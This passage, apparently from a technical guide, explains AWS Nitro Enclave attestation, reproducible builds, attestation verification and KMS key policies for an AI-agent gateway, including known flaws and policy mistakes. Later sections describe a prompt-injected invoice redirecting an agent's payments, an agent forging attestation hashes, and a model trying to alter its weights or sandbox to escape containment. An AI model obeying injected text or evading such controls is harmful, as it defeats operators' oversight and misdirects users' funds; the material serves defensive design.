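The kernel, init and NSM driver in the company's image come precompiled with nitro-cli. In February 2024, Trail of Bits compared three copies of each for version 1.2.2: the one installed on an AWS instance, the one in AWS's code repository, and one the researchers built from AWS's source. The installed kernel matched the repository's but not the researchers' build, probably because the configuration differed. All three copies of init differed from one another, as did all three copies of the driver. Ordinary build differences could explain this, but to rule out tampering, an outsider would have had to reverse-engineer the programs.

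AWS has since made the check easier by publishing instructions for building the kernel, init, the driver and linuxkit (the tool that packs the ramdisks) from source with Nix, either directly or inside Docker. Trail of Bits had also found that linuxkit was outdated, at version 0.8. According to release notes collected by NewReleases, a site that tracks software updates, nitro-cli 1.3.2 replaced it with a build based on version 1.2.0. But the build instructions do not prove that their output matches the files AWS ships, so a reviewer should repeat the 2024 comparison on the version the company uses, or build the image from their own builds of those files.

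This also limits what AWS's walkthrough proves. Everyone who follows it gets the same PCR1 because they install the same prebuilt kernel and init from one package. Matching values show that they all have AWS's files, but not that those files were built from AWS's published source.

Trail of Bits also found a weakness in the formulas. They join the sections without marking where one ends and the next begins, and they leave out the section headers, which record the lengths. With two short sections, "ab" followed by "c" gives the same hash as "a" followed by "bc". An attacker could therefore move bytes from the start of the application ramdisk to the end of the bootstrap ramdisk without changing PCR0. Trail of Bits knew of no way to exploit this, but recommended checking PCR1 and PCR2 too, since both would change. Even with those checks, the boundary between the kernel and the command line is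 unmarked, because PCR1 joins them in the same way.

AWS published its specification of the format in June 2024, four months after Trail of Bits complained that none existed. The specification confirms that the hashes still exclude the headers. The metadata is also still unmeasured, so anyone can change the build time or the image's name without changing a register. This is harmless as long as nobody bases a security decision on the metadata.

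### A public record of releases

A reproducible build lets a customer check a release they know about. It does not reveal whether the company also built a second version that copies one customer's token, had that version approved for an afternoon, and then withdrew it.

A transparency log can expose this. It is a public list that the company can extend but cannot quietly rewrite. The entry for each gateway release might give the version number, the hash of the source code, the build instructions and the PCR values. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) notes that such logs typically use a Merkle tree, which hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single top value covers the whole list. If somebody alters an old entry, the top value is no longer consistent with the one readers saved earlier.

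A dishonest log operator could still show one history to the targeted customer and another to everyone else. To catch this, readers have to compare the top values they were shown, or independent witnesses have to vouch for one. The log also has to contain every release. AWS KMS doesn't consult a log, so in the gateway's case somebody has to compare the key's policy with the log and report it if the policy approves a measurement that was never published. An app that checks attestation on a user's phone could check the log itself and refuse any measurement that isn't there.

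The list of approved values must be stored outside the image, because writing an image's own hash into it would change the hash. AWS's *Verify enclave counterparties with reproducible builds and cryptographic attestation* proposes a "notary" service that stores approved measurements and accepts a new one only when enough authorised people have signed it. For open-source software, AWS points to Sigstore, a public service.

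### Approving exact code or approving a signer

The owner of the master key M has to decide which registers its policy will check. Requiring PCR0 ties the key to one exact image, so every release, even a one-line fix, needs a policy change before the new enclave can get a key. This is inconvenient, but it also provides protection because someone has to make a decision about each version.

Requiring PCR8 ties the key to a signing certificate instead, so a newly signed release works immediately. AWS recommends using PCR3 and PCR8 together for the most flexibility, because the policy still works when the image or the instance changes. But neither register covers the code, so anyone who can sign an image and start it on an instance with the right role can run a gateway that prints every customer's token, and KMS will give it the data key.

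With PCR8, the customers' tokens are only as safe as the signing key. AWS's instructions in 2024 had developers put the private key on an AWS instance to sign the image, which Trail of Bits advised against. If that instance were also the parent, an intruder could take the key and sign their own enclave. According to release notes on NewReleases, nitro-cli has been able to sign with a key held in KMS, separately from the build, since version 1.4.0. AWS documents the command in *nitro-cli sign-eif*. Someone still has to restrict who can request a signature from KMS. Fireblocks, a company that safeguards digital assets, builds and signs its enclaves inside another enclave. This builder enclave first checks that several maintainers have approved the code, and a secrets store releases the signing key to it only after checking its attestation.

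A policy based on PCR8 also accepts old releases. If last year's gateway had a serious flaw, an intruder on the parent could start that version and receive the key, because it was signed with the same certificate. Expiry dates help somewhat, because nitro-cli does not start an image whose certificate has expired. But AWS describes this only as a failure of the nitro-cli command, and an intruder who controls the parent does not have to use that tool.

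A policy that checks PCR8 still has to change when the signing certificate is renewed. AWS writes that images signed with the same key have the same PCR8, but its specification defines PCR8 as a hash of that certificate, which includes the expiry date. Renewing the certificate therefore changes PCR8 even if the key stays the same. The certificate in AWS's sample command lasts 20 days.

PCR8 suits a service that changes often and has a well-guarded signing process. The gateway company promises its customers that only reviewed code can open their tokens, so it should require PCR0, along with PCR1 and PCR2. It can also require PCR8, so that a wrong hash in the policy does not admit an unsigned image. PCR4 would tie the key to one virtual machine and lock the gateway out whenever that machine was replaced.

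### How mistakes show up

Most errors in this process stop the system from working, which is inconvenient but safe. An expired signing certificate prevents the enclave from starting (error codes E36, E39 and E11). A missing library version stops the build. Two of the 27 projects that Wilde and colleagues tried would not compile because a dependency was no longer available.

A developer who starts an enclave with --debug-mode or --attach-console can read its console output, but the PCR values in its attestation document are then all zeros. A gateway that previously received its key is therefore refused, even though its code hasn't changed. The developer has to restart the enclave without the option. Adding zeros to the list of approved values would be dangerous, especially in a verifier that the company wrote itself, because every debug enclave has the same zeros whatever program it runs.

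A wrong measurement can also come from the tool that reads the image. Trail of Bits found that `nitro-cli describe-eif` interprets the file differently from the hypervisor, so the values it reports for a specially made image could differ from the ones the image starts with. It advises building a stranger's image from source, or running it and using `nitro-cli describe-enclaves`, which gets the values from the hypervisor.

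## Checking an attestation document and reading what it proves

A list of approved PCR values only helps someone who can tell a genuine attestation document from a forged or outdated one. AWS KMS can verify these documents, as Trail of Bits notes, so the gateway company doesn't have to write a verifier to get its data key, but its customers may need one. Before handing over an access token for its accounting system, a customer can request an attestation document from the enclave and check that the reviewed gateway produced it.

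### What the document contains

A program in the enclave requests the attestation document through the Nitro Secure Module (NSM), and the hypervisor fills it in and signs it. Gonzalez's *Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves* gives the document's size as about 5 KiB without optional data. The document is encoded in CBOR, a compact binary format, inside a signed wrapper called COSE_Sign1. The wrapper has four parts: a header naming the signature algorithm, a second header that Nitro leaves empty, the document itself, and a 96-byte signature. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* defines the document's fields.

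| Field | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| module_id | Identifier of the Nitro module that issued the document | Hypervisor |
| timestamp | Time of creation, in milliseconds since the start of 1970 | Hypervisor |
| digest | Name of the hash function, always SHA384 | Hypervisor |
| pcrs | Values of all locked registers, numbered from 0 to 31 | Hypervisor; the program can add to spare registers |
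| certificate | Certificate for the key that signed this document | AWS's certificate hierarchy |
| cabundle | Certificates from AWS's root down to the issuer of that certificate | AWS's certificate hierarchy |
| public_key (optional) | A key with which others can encrypt data for the enclave | Program in the enclave |
| user_data (optional) | Anything the program wants the signature to cover | Program in the enclave |
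| nonce (optional) | The requester's fresh random value | Requester, by way of the program |

AWS's definition allows up to 1,024 bytes in each optional field. Rust Digger's *Nitro Enclaves Attestation Process*, a copy of an AWS developer guide, limits user_data and nonce to 512 bytes. A protocol that has to work with every verifier should keep both fields within the lower limit.

### The checks, and what gets through without them

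The verifier first decodes the wrapper and the document, and rejects anything malformed. The AWS guide requires every mandatory field to be present and no field to be null. A careless parser might accept a document with a duplicate field, so one part of the verifier could check the first copy while another acts on the second. The verifier should accept the wrapper with or without a tag in front. The standard allows the tag and AWS's example shows it, but Gonzalez found that the NSM left it out.

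The verifier next checks the certificate chain, starting with the signing key's certificate and following the signatures up to AWS's root certificate, which it must already have from a separate, trusted source. The bundle in the document also includes a root, but a verifier that trusted it would accept forgeries, because an attacker can create their own root, issue certificates under it and sign a document with any PCR values they like. Gonzalez's sample program therefore skips the first certificate in the bundle and reads the root from a file.

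AWS publishes its root certificate for download with a fingerprint that begins 64:1A:03:21. The copied guide gives a different value beside the download link, beginning 8cf60e2b, which is probably the hash of the zip file containing the certificate. A developer who compares that hash with the certificate's fingerprint will wrongly suspect tampering.

The guide also tells verifiers to check what each certificate allows its key to do. The signing key's certificate allows it to sign documents but not other certificates. If a verifier skipped this check, a thief who stole one signing key could issue certificates for more keys, with any expiry date.

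Gonzalez writes that the certificate for the signing key expires three hours after AWS issues it. AWS tells verifiers to turn off checking against revocation lists, which name certificates that an issuer has cancelled, so only expiry ends the usefulness of a stolen key. Asad and colleagues, by contrast, tell verifiers of AMD's SEV-SNP reports to consult AMD's revocation list. Gonzalez's text says to make sure that the certificate has not expired, but the sample code switches off the time check, possibly because it reads a saved document that would fail after three hours. If a developer copied the code into a live service, the service would accept documents of any age.

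A valid chain shows that AWS vouches for a key, but not that this key signed the document in question. An intruder on the parent instance could take a genuine document, leave its certificates alone and replace the PCR values with approved ones. Only the signature check catches this. With K for the public key in the signing certificate, the verifier rebuilds the signed message from the bytes it received and requires

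Verify(K, ("Signature1", header, empty, document), signature) = true

Software has failed at this step. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) records a flaw in Witness, a tool for collecting evidence about how software was built. Witness checks a related AWS document that identifies an ordinary instance, and it could accept one whose signature was missing, empty or wrong.

The verifier can now compare the PCRs with the values it expects. Without this comparison, any enclave on AWS would pass, including one an attacker had just started with their own program. A partial comparison can be nearly as bad. NVD's *CVE-2025-64186 Detail* describes a flaw in a software kit from Evervault, a payment security service, that let incomplete documents pass before version 1.3.2. Miggo's *CVE-2025-64186* explains that the kit replaced a missing register with an empty string instead of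 raising an error, and its comparison then accepted the empty string. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-64186* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 8.7 out of 10, though it mainly affected people who used the kit with enclaves hosted outside Evervault. A verifier should check every register on its own list of required registers and reject the document if any is absent, all zeros or different from the expected value.

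A document that passes all of these checks may still be an old one that someone is replaying. The customer can guard against this by accepting only a document that contains the nonce it has just sent. According to the guide, a nonce should have a limited lifetime, and most services should consider using each one only once. Trail of Bits recommends that the enclave refuse short nonces. A one-byte nonce has only 256 possible values, so an intruder on the parent could request a document for each value and replay the matching one when the customer sends a nonce. Trail of Bits also advises checking the timestamp, which the hypervisor sets.

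Replay does less damage when the customer uses the document only to encrypt something. If the intruder replays an old document, the customer encrypts the token to the public key in it, but the intruder still lacks the private key needed to decrypt it. The guide therefore says services might do without a nonce for requests that change nothing on their side. AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* says AWS KMS does not use the nonce or the user data when it checks an attested instance. But if user_data contains an order, such as "issue invoice 118", replaying the document could cause the invoice to be issued twice.

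The customer's software should read the public key and user data only after these checks. It has to take the key from the signed document, not from the surrounding message, because the parent can put its own key in that message and read the token. An impostor can still pass the nonce check by forwarding the customer's challenge to the real enclave and returning its genuine answer, so the customer also has to use the key or otherwise tie the connection to the document. Imamura ties the connection between two Nitro enclaves to the document by putting the nonce in its own field and information about the session in user_data.

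An auditor who examines last month's document has to check whether the certificates were valid on the date in its timestamp. The document shows only what was true then, and it is reliable only if nobody has since stolen the signing key, because a thief could use the key to sign a backdated forgery.

### What a valid document establishes

The table applies only if the document has passed every check and AWS's hypervisor and signing keys are sound. Asad and colleagues describe much the same limits on what AMD's reports prove.

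| Claim | Does the document establish it? |
|---|---|
| A genuine Nitro hypervisor issued it | Yes |
| The enclave started from the image with these measurements | Yes, but linking the image to source code takes a reproducible build or an attested one |
| The parent had a particular role and instance ID | Yes, through PCR3 and PCR4 |
| Something inside the enclave supplied the public key and user data | Yes, but not which program there supplied them |
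| The user data is true | Only if the code that wrote it is reliable |
| The hypervisor is a particular version | No; the document has no field for this |
| The code is correct or safe | No |
| Nobody has compromised the enclave since launch | No |
| Side channels are closed | No |

AMD's report includes more information about the platform, such as firmware versions and whether certain protections are active, so a verifier can refuse a machine with outdated firmware. A Nitro customer leaves those matters to AWS.

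Side channels leak information indirectly, for example through the timing of memory accesses. Trail of Bits explains that an enclave may share part of the processor's cache with its parent. A company can avoid this by allocating processor cores carefully, but the attestation's standard fields don't show whether it has done so. For users to rely on that information, the company has to add it to the attestation.

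### The claim that a system "runs as intended"

Attestation can show that an enclave launched with the expected code, if the outsider checking it knows what to expect. Showing that the enclave is trustworthy takes a further argument about what the code does. AWS keeps to the narrower claim in its article on reproducible builds, which says an outsider can verify that they are interacting with "the expected code" in a trusted AWS environment. It is less careful when it describes attestation as a way to show, from an enclave's code and configuration, that it is "a trustworthy entity". That comes close to the claim, often made, that attestation proves a system runs as intended.

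Suppose the reviewed gateway checks whether an agent may issue invoices but not for which customer. Any agent with that permission could then issue invoices in any other customer's name. The image still has the approved PCR0, every signature is valid, and KMS releases the data key, because the accidental bug is part of the program the gateway company meant to run.

An attack after launch leaves the measurements unchanged too. If a malformed invoice lets an intruder take over the gateway's memory, the enclave can keep producing valid documents. Asad and colleagues point out a worse case, in which the intruder gets in before the program requests its document and makes the program include the intruder's public key. A customer who performed every check correctly would then encrypt the token with that key, and the intruder could decrypt it.

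In *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve*, Zain, Mähn and colleagues (2025) present what they call the first machine-checked proof that remote attestation resists forgery. They compare a real verifier, which checks signatures, with an ideal one, which accepts only statements recorded as signed by the attester. If an attacker cannot tell the two apart, forging an attestation is as hard as forging a signature. The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure, which the team could not prove for the underlying signature operations in its framework. The result supports the first row of the table, but the proof does not cover what the attested software does once it is running.

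### Inputs that arrive after launch

A reviewer can read most of what determines the gateway's behaviour in its source code. A language model's behaviour depends far more on data: its weights, its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), text it retrieves from documents, and results from the tools it calls. A small public model can go into the enclave image, where PCR2 covers it. Secret weights cannot go there unencrypted, because the parent can read the image file. They usually arrive after launch, so the launch measurement is the same whichever weights are used.

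*Double Blind Evals* describes a pilot with this arrangement, on a confidential VM with an Nvidia GPU. Google streamed the weights of its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model into the attested environment during initialisation, and outside evaluators supplied secret test prompts. The design relies on each side approving the code before it runs. Either side may hide code that calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. In the pilot, Google could not run Gemini using only open-source components without a large engineering effort, so the evaluators accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect or check against the list. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google in part to keep their prompts secret, although the design was supposed to protect the prompts from Google.

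Measured code can extend the guarantee to data that arrives after launch. The simplest way is to put the expected hash of the weights into the program and have it reject weights that don't match. The launch measurement covers both the hash and the code that enforces it, but every new set of weights requires a new image and a new PCR0.

A more flexible program hashes whatever it receives and reports the result in user_data. With w for the weights and p for the system prompt, it could ask for a document containing

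user_data = H(w) ‖ H(p)

A customer would check the document as usual and then compare the two hashes with published ones. At 48 bytes each, ten hashes fit in the 512-byte limit. For a longer list, the program can report a hash of the list and send the list separately. The program must hash the same copy of the weights that it loads. If it hashed one download and then fetched the file again through the parent, an intruder on the parent could supply different weights the second time.

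Spare registers offer a third way. Docs.rs' *turnkey_proofs 0.7.0*, the documentation of a programming library for enclaves, shows the NSM requests for extending a register with new data and for locking it against further changes. If the program extends register 16, for example, first with the hash of the weights and then with that of the prompt, the usual register rule gives

PCR16 = H(H(Z ‖ H(w)) ‖ H(p))

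where Z is again 48 zero bytes. The program then has to lock the register, because AWS defines the list of PCRs in the document as the locked ones. If it forgot to, register 16 would be missing, and a verifier with Evervault's flaw might not notice.

The choice between user_data and a register matters when an AI agent can run commands inside the enclave. Nitro's signature does not show which program in the enclave requested the document, so an agent with access to the NSM could request one with false hashes in user_data, but it could not change a register that the loader had locked before the agent started. A designer can use a register for weights and prompts that stay fixed. Values that change with each request can go in user_data, provided that the agent cannot reach the NSM directly.

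Confidential VMs have similar tools. *Attestable Audit* describes how Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture logs a hash of each file the machine opens that is covered by a policy, and adds each entry to a protected register. A verifier checks the log against the register and can then reject a machine that loaded a library with a known flaw.

Retrieved text and tool results are harder to handle because nobody can approve their hashes in advance. For example, an invoice has no hash to approve until the supplier writes it. Measured code can still record what an agent read and answered, as the agent system in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* does by putting inputs and outputs into Nitro attestation documents. This record can help an investigator identify the text later, but it doesn't show whether the text was correct or safe.

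An agent in a perfectly attested enclave can still follow an injected instruction. Suppose it reads a supplier's invoice with a line telling it to send all future payments to a new account. The hardware keeps the parent from reading the agent's memory, but the invoice arrives as ordinary input. If the model obeys, it does so while running the approved code with the right weights and prompt. The gateway's rules still have to stop the payment, and attestation helps by showing that the gateway started from an image that includes those rules.

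*Double Blind Evals* speculates that attestation could also contain a very capable model during testing, because any attempt by the model to alter its weights, its sandbox or the software around it would change the enclave's hash and stop the machine at once. But a launch measurement stays the same when memory changes later, and in the pilot the weights arrived after launch, so the measurement did not cover them. Stopping a model that rewrote its own weights would require separate measured code, which the model could not alter, to keep hashing the weights and shut the machine down if they changed.

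### Attesting a property instead of a hash

A customer would usually rather know that the gateway sends tokens only to the accounting system than that its hash begins with fac540c3. *Attestable Audit* traces the idea of attesting properties instead of hashes to two papers from 2004. Haldar, Chandra and Franz proposed a trusted virtual machine that reports properties of the code it runs, and Sadeghi and Stüble argued that relying parties care about properties, not about which program has them. A 2006 protocol had a trusted certifier vouch that a configuration had a given property. A 2008 version replaced the certifier with a published list of acceptable configurations and let a machine prove that it ran one of them without revealing which. Somebody still had to inspect the code in the listed configurations, and a company that keeps its source code secret may not allow that.

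*Attestable Audit*, published in October 2026, hands the inspection to a program that runs in a TEE. The design adds this auditor to the attested builder, which links a hash of the source code to the measurement of the finished program. The auditor receives the secret source S, the build configuration C and, if needed, private supporting material A, such as a formal proof. It runs the chosen tests, which might be a search for common security mistakes, a barrage of random inputs or a review by an AI model. The two programs then produce signed reports that commit to these records:

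builder: H(S), H(C), m

auditor: H(S), H(C), H(A), audit settings, verdict

A customer first obtains the running enclave's measurement through ordinary attestation. They then check both reports and confirm that the builder and auditor were the published versions. Finally, they check that H(S) and H(C) are the same in both records and that m matches the running enclave. If every check passes, the running program came from source code that received that verdict. The customer never sees the source code, and the company cannot pair a clean audit of one program with the build of another.

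The prototype covers a small part of this. It runs inside an Intel SGX enclave, where it checks a Python script's syntax and scans the script with Bandit, a tool that looks for common security problems. It then produces a genuine SGX attestation that commits to the verdict and the script's hash. This shows that existing audit tools can run in an enclave without changes to their algorithms. The prototype's record leaves out the build configuration and audit settings, so a customer could not use it for the final comparison. The implementation also stops at generating the certificate, so the complete chain from a secret program to a verified property of a running enclave is still a design.

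Customers would also still have to trust the compiler inside the builder and the audit tool. A flawed or malicious compiler would undermine the result, as would a faulty audit tool, so the design requires both to be open to inspection. Libraries that the program loads from its environment at run time may fall outside the audit. The paper recommends that a neutral party host the builder and auditor, because a company with physical access to the hardware might extract its keys and forge certificates. A company could also run 20 audits and show customers only the one that went well, so customers should specify in advance which audit they want and with which settings.

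The verdict also shows only what the underlying test can show. A formal proof can establish a precise statement under stated assumptions, while a clean Bandit scan shows only that Bandit's rules found nothing.

For language models, the paper suggests auditing the weights directly. An auditor with a protected GPU would run a benchmark, such as one for resistance to prompt injection, and sign the score and a hash of the weights. An open-source server would later hash the weights it loads and include that hash in its own attestation, so that a customer could match the weights to the score. The prototype does not include this, and even if it did, the score would be an average over the benchmark's examples. If a model resisted 99% of injected instructions, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts of the same difficulty would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least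 once.

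## Setting up a key that is released only to attested code

AWS KMS checks attestation documents itself, so the gateway company only has to write the policy on the master key M and make the gateway send KMS the right requests. A mistake in the policy can let programs outside the enclave use the key while the gateway keeps working normally, so everyday use will not reveal the mistake.

### A condition on the key and an encrypted reply

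In notes from August 2026, Trail of Bits describes two separate ways that KMS protects a data key. The key policy can require particular PCR values, and KMS encrypts its reply with the public key in the attestation document, so only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

Either protection alone would let an intruder on the parent obtain the data key D. If KMS checked the measurements but returned D in readable form, the intruder could copy the gateway's document into their own request and read D from the reply. If KMS encrypted its replies but did not check the measurements, the intruder could start an enclave with their own program and receive D there. They could also send a request without a document, because KMS then replies in readable form.

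The gateway also needs ordinary AWS permission. Every request to KMS carries credentials for a role in Identity and Access Management (IAM), the AWS system that controls what each person and program in an account may do. The gateway usually gets temporary credentials from its parent, so an intruder on the parent has them too. With a sound policy, the intruder can't use them to decrypt anything without the right attestation document.

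AWS lists five KMS operations that accept an attestation document. For each one, KMS encrypts the secret part of the reply with the enclave's public key.

| KMS operation | Secret in the reply | Accepts an attestation document? |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypt | The decrypted data | Yes |
| GenerateDataKey | A new data key | Yes |
| GenerateDataKeyPair | A new private key | Yes |
| DeriveSharedSecret | A secret shared with another key holder | Yes |
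| GenerateRandom | Random bytes | Yes |
| Encrypt | None | No |
| ReEncrypt | None | No |

ReEncrypt decrypts a ciphertext inside KMS and encrypts the content again under another master key. Neither Encrypt nor ReEncrypt returns a secret, but a policy cannot restrict them to an enclave because their requests have no field for the attestation document. The gateway therefore encrypts tokens itself with data keys instead of having KMS encrypt them with M.

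### From a new data key to an open token

The example below follows the order of AWS's setup instructions, for a customer called Harbour Bakery.

1. Create a data key. A setup program calls GenerateDataKey on M. KMS returns D in readable form together with E(M, D). The request includes an encryption context, a public label such as "customer = harbour-bakery". KMS will decrypt E(M, D) later only if the request repeats the label exactly, down to the capital letters.
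2. Encrypt the credential. The program computes E(D, token) with an ordinary cryptographic library, then erases D and the token.
3. Store both ciphertexts. AWS's Encryption SDK, a software kit, puts E(M, D) in the header of the encrypted file, which keeps the two together.
4. Launch the enclave. The parent starts the gateway and passes it the ciphertexts and the temporary credentials.
5. Request attestation. The gateway creates an RSA key pair, keeps the private key in its memory and obtains an attestation document containing the public key.
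6. Call Decrypt. The gateway puts the document in a field called Recipient:

```
KeyId:              full resource name of M
CiphertextBlob:     E(M, D)
EncryptionContext:  customer = harbour-bakery
Recipient:
  AttestationDocument:     the signed document
  KeyEncryptionAlgorithm:  RSAES_OAEP_SHA_256
```

7. Wait for the checks. KMS verifies AWS's signature, rejects a document more than five minutes old, and compares the PCR values with the policy. A caller cannot supply a signing certificate of their own. If everything matches, KMS decrypts D and replies:

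```
KeyId:                   full resource name of M
CiphertextForRecipient:  D, encrypted to the gateway's public key
Plaintext:               empty
```

8. Open the reply. According to Anjuna, a company that sells enclave software, CiphertextForRecipient follows RFC 5652, a standard format for encrypted messages. KMS encrypts D with a one-time AES key and encrypts that key with the gateway's RSA public key. The gateway reverses both steps, recovers D and decrypts the token.

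AWS's *Decrypt*, the reference page for this call, allows only the one value shown for KeyEncryptionAlgorithm.

In steps 1 and 2, the token and D both exist in readable form on an ordinary machine. The gateway can avoid this by doing the setup itself. The customer checks the gateway's attestation document and encrypts the token to the public key in it, and the gateway calls GenerateDataKey with its own attestation document. KMS then returns E(M, D) for storage and a copy of D that only the gateway can decrypt.

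If an outside program needs permission to call GenerateDataKey or Encrypt during setup, Trail of Bits recommends revoking it afterwards. Somebody with that permission could encrypt a token of their choosing and replace the bakery's stored token with it. The gateway would then decrypt the attacker's token, log in to the attacker's accounting account and file the bakery's invoices there.

AWS's Nitro Enclaves SDK adds the Recipient field to every request automatically. Developers using AWS's other SDKs, which have supported the field since March 2023, have to fill it in themselves. Trail of Bits nonetheless advises against using the C version of the enclave SDK because it found flaws that could let the parent attack the enclave.

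### Checks inside the gateway

KMS authenticates the enclave, but the gateway must also make sure it is using the right ciphertext and the right key. An intruder on the parent could swap two customers' stored records, so that a request from the bakery retrieves a brewery's token and the invoice goes into the brewery's books. The encryption context prevents this only if the gateway takes the customer's name from the authenticated request, because the intruder could swap a name kept in the stored record along with the ciphertext.

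The intruder could also supply a ciphertext made under a different, unprotected master key. KMS can identify the key from the ciphertext, so the KeyId field is optional for keys like M, but AWS recommends filling it in so that KMS rejects a ciphertext made under any other key. Trail of Bits advises putting M's full resource name in the measured image, sending it with each request and comparing it with the KeyId in the reply. A short alias is riskier because the parent could give the gateway credentials for another AWS account, where the same alias points to a different key.

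These checks depend on an encrypted connection that starts inside the enclave. The attestation document isn't tied to the rest of the request, so a parent that could alter traffic might change the key's name on the way out and change it back in the reply. It could also invent a data key, encrypt it to the gateway's public key, and present it as KMS's reply. The gateway should therefore accept only certificates issued by Amazon's own certificate authority, and the image should include that authority's certificate. Trail of Bits thinks the connection probably ends outside the hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices that hold the master keys. If so, an AWS insider could in theory interfere between the end of the connection and the modules.

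### Many customers, and one very large file

If the gateway company encrypts each customer's tokens with a separate data key, a leaked key exposes only that customer's tokens. AWS charges for each KMS call and limits the call rate, so the gateway should not call KMS every time an agent issues an invoice. It can fetch a customer's data key on first use and keep it in memory. It also needs to limit how many calls its users can trigger, since an attacker could otherwise run up the bill or exhaust the quota.

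To replace a data key, the gateway has to decrypt the token with the old key, generate a new key and encrypt the token again. ReEncrypt cannot do this under attestation, and it would only change the master key that encrypts D. Rotating M, which AWS automates, does not lock out anyone who can already get old data keys decrypted. For a single access token, the simplest remedy after a leak is for the customer to cancel the token and issue another.

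The same pattern works for model weights. Decrypt returns at most 4,096 bytes, so sending a 16 GB weight file through KMS in pieces would take about 3.9 million calls, compared with one call when using a data key. The model's owner encrypts the file with D and stores the result beside E(M, D). The attested machine downloads both, gets D from KMS and decrypts the file in its own memory. The owner should encrypt the file in blocks and bind each block to its position and the model's version, so that the parent cannot reorder blocks or mix two versions unnoticed.

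If one company owns the weights and another runs the machine, M can stay in the owner's AWS account. KMS allows a key in one account to be used from another, so the owner's key policy can name the operator's role and the approved measurements. The operator's administrators cannot change that policy.

A large model needs an attested instance, and the policy for an instance must use different names for the measurements than the policy for an enclave. AWS's *Condition keys for NitroTPM* gives them the prefix NitroTPMPCR, while the names for an enclave begin with PCR. A condition written for one kind of attestation document does not match the other.

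### A key policy, line by line

A short policy for the gateway could look like this. The role names are invented, and each dotted value stands for a full measurement of 96 hexadecimal digits.

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ReviewedGatewayOnly",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["kms:Decrypt", "kms:GenerateDataKey"],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/gateway-parent"},
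      "Condition": {"StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
        "kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR0": "fac540c3...",
        "kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR1": "...",
        "kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR2": "..."
      }}
    },
    {
      "Sid": "AdministrationWithoutUse",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["kms:DescribeKey", "kms:GetKeyPolicy",
                 "kms:PutKeyPolicy", "kms:EnableKey", "kms:DisableKey"],
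      "Resource": "*",
      "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/key-admin"}
    }
  ]
}
```

- `Version` is the edition of AWS's policy language. It stays the same when the company edits the policy.
- `Sid` is a label for human readers.
- `Effect` makes the statement a permission. KMS refuses anything that no statement allows.
- `Action` lists the permitted operations. The gateway needs Decrypt to open old tokens and GenerateDataKey to store new ones.
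- `Resource` looks alarming, but in a key policy the asterisk means only the key to which the policy belongs.
- `Principal` is the role whose credentials the request must carry, in this case the parent's.
- `Condition` holds the approved measurements, and all of them must match. The comparison ignores the difference between capital and small letters. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* confirms that a request without an attestation document fails the condition. It also offers the name ImageSha384, which is the same value as PCR0.

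The second statement lets an administrator read and change the policy or disable the key, but not decrypt anything. This restriction guards against accidents more than malice, since an administrator who can change the policy can also give themselves permission to decrypt.

The company could add PCR3 to the condition. Together, PCR3 and the named role make it harder for an outsider to run the approved image on their own instance, where side-channel attacks might be easier, according to Trail of Bits.

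### A policy that looks locked but is not

Trail of Bits gives an example of a policy that is "likely to be insecure". One statement resembles the gateway's, with a named role and a required PCR0. Another stands before it:

```
{
  "Sid": "AccountAccess",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "kms:*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:root"}
}
```

AWS's *How can I prevent IAM policies from allowing a user or role* explains that this line refers to the whole account, not to the root user, which is the account's all-powerful owner login. AWS's *Default key policy* adds that the statement gives no individual role permission by itself, but lets the account's IAM policies grant permission for any action on the key. Access is therefore not limited to the enclave and the root user.

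KMS allows a request if at least one statement permits it and none forbids it, and a condition restricts only the statement that contains it. Suppose the company has a reporting tool whose role has an IAM policy allowing Decrypt on every key in the account. An intruder who takes over the tool and has access to the stored ciphertexts sends E(M, D) to KMS without an attestation document. The enclave's statement does not apply, but the account-wide statement and the tool's IAM policy together permit the request, so KMS returns D unencrypted.

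Granting Decrypt to the parent's own role is more dangerous. A developer may do this with an IAM policy, thinking that the gateway needs the permission. An intruder on the parent could then use the role's credentials to decrypt every customer's token without using the enclave.

This mistake is easy to make because AWS supplies the account-wide statement. It is the entire default policy for a key created by a program, and the first statement for a key created in AWS's web console. A developer who adds an enclave statement beneath it ends up with the policy in Trail of Bits' example. The console also adds permission for Encrypt, Decrypt and ReEncrypt, with no attestation condition, if the developer selects the parent's role as a "key user".

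Whether a particular key is exposed depends on the IAM policies in the account. Even if none grants access now, someone who manages IAM can later add one that does without changing the key policy, and a reviewer who watches only the key policy would miss it.

Trail of Bits recommends naming a specific user or role instead of the account, or adding a statement that explicitly denies access to everyone but the root user. Replacing "root" with a role name is not enough if "kms:*" stays, because the named administrator should not have permission to decrypt either. The policy in the previous part names a role and does not give it that permission. The drawback is that if somebody deletes the role, the company has to ask AWS Support to restore access to the key.

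AWS suggests a smaller change, which is to replace "Action": "kms:*" with "NotAction": "kms:Decrypt", so that the statement covers everything except Decrypt. This closes the direct route but leaves ReEncrypt open. A role with permission for ReEncrypt on both keys could move the data key to a second master key M₂ and decrypt it there:

E(M, D) → ReEncrypt → E(M₂, D) → Decrypt → D

The altered statement also leaves PutKeyPolicy open, so a role with the right permissions could rewrite the policy. Listing the few permitted actions is safer than excluding one.

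A company that has to keep the account-wide statement can add an explicit refusal, which overrides every permission:

```
{
  "Sid": "NoUseWithoutApprovedCode",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["kms:Decrypt", "kms:GenerateDataKey*",
             "kms:Encrypt", "kms:ReEncrypt*"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Condition": {"StringNotEqualsIgnoreCase": {
    "kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR0": "fac540c3..."
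  }}
}
```

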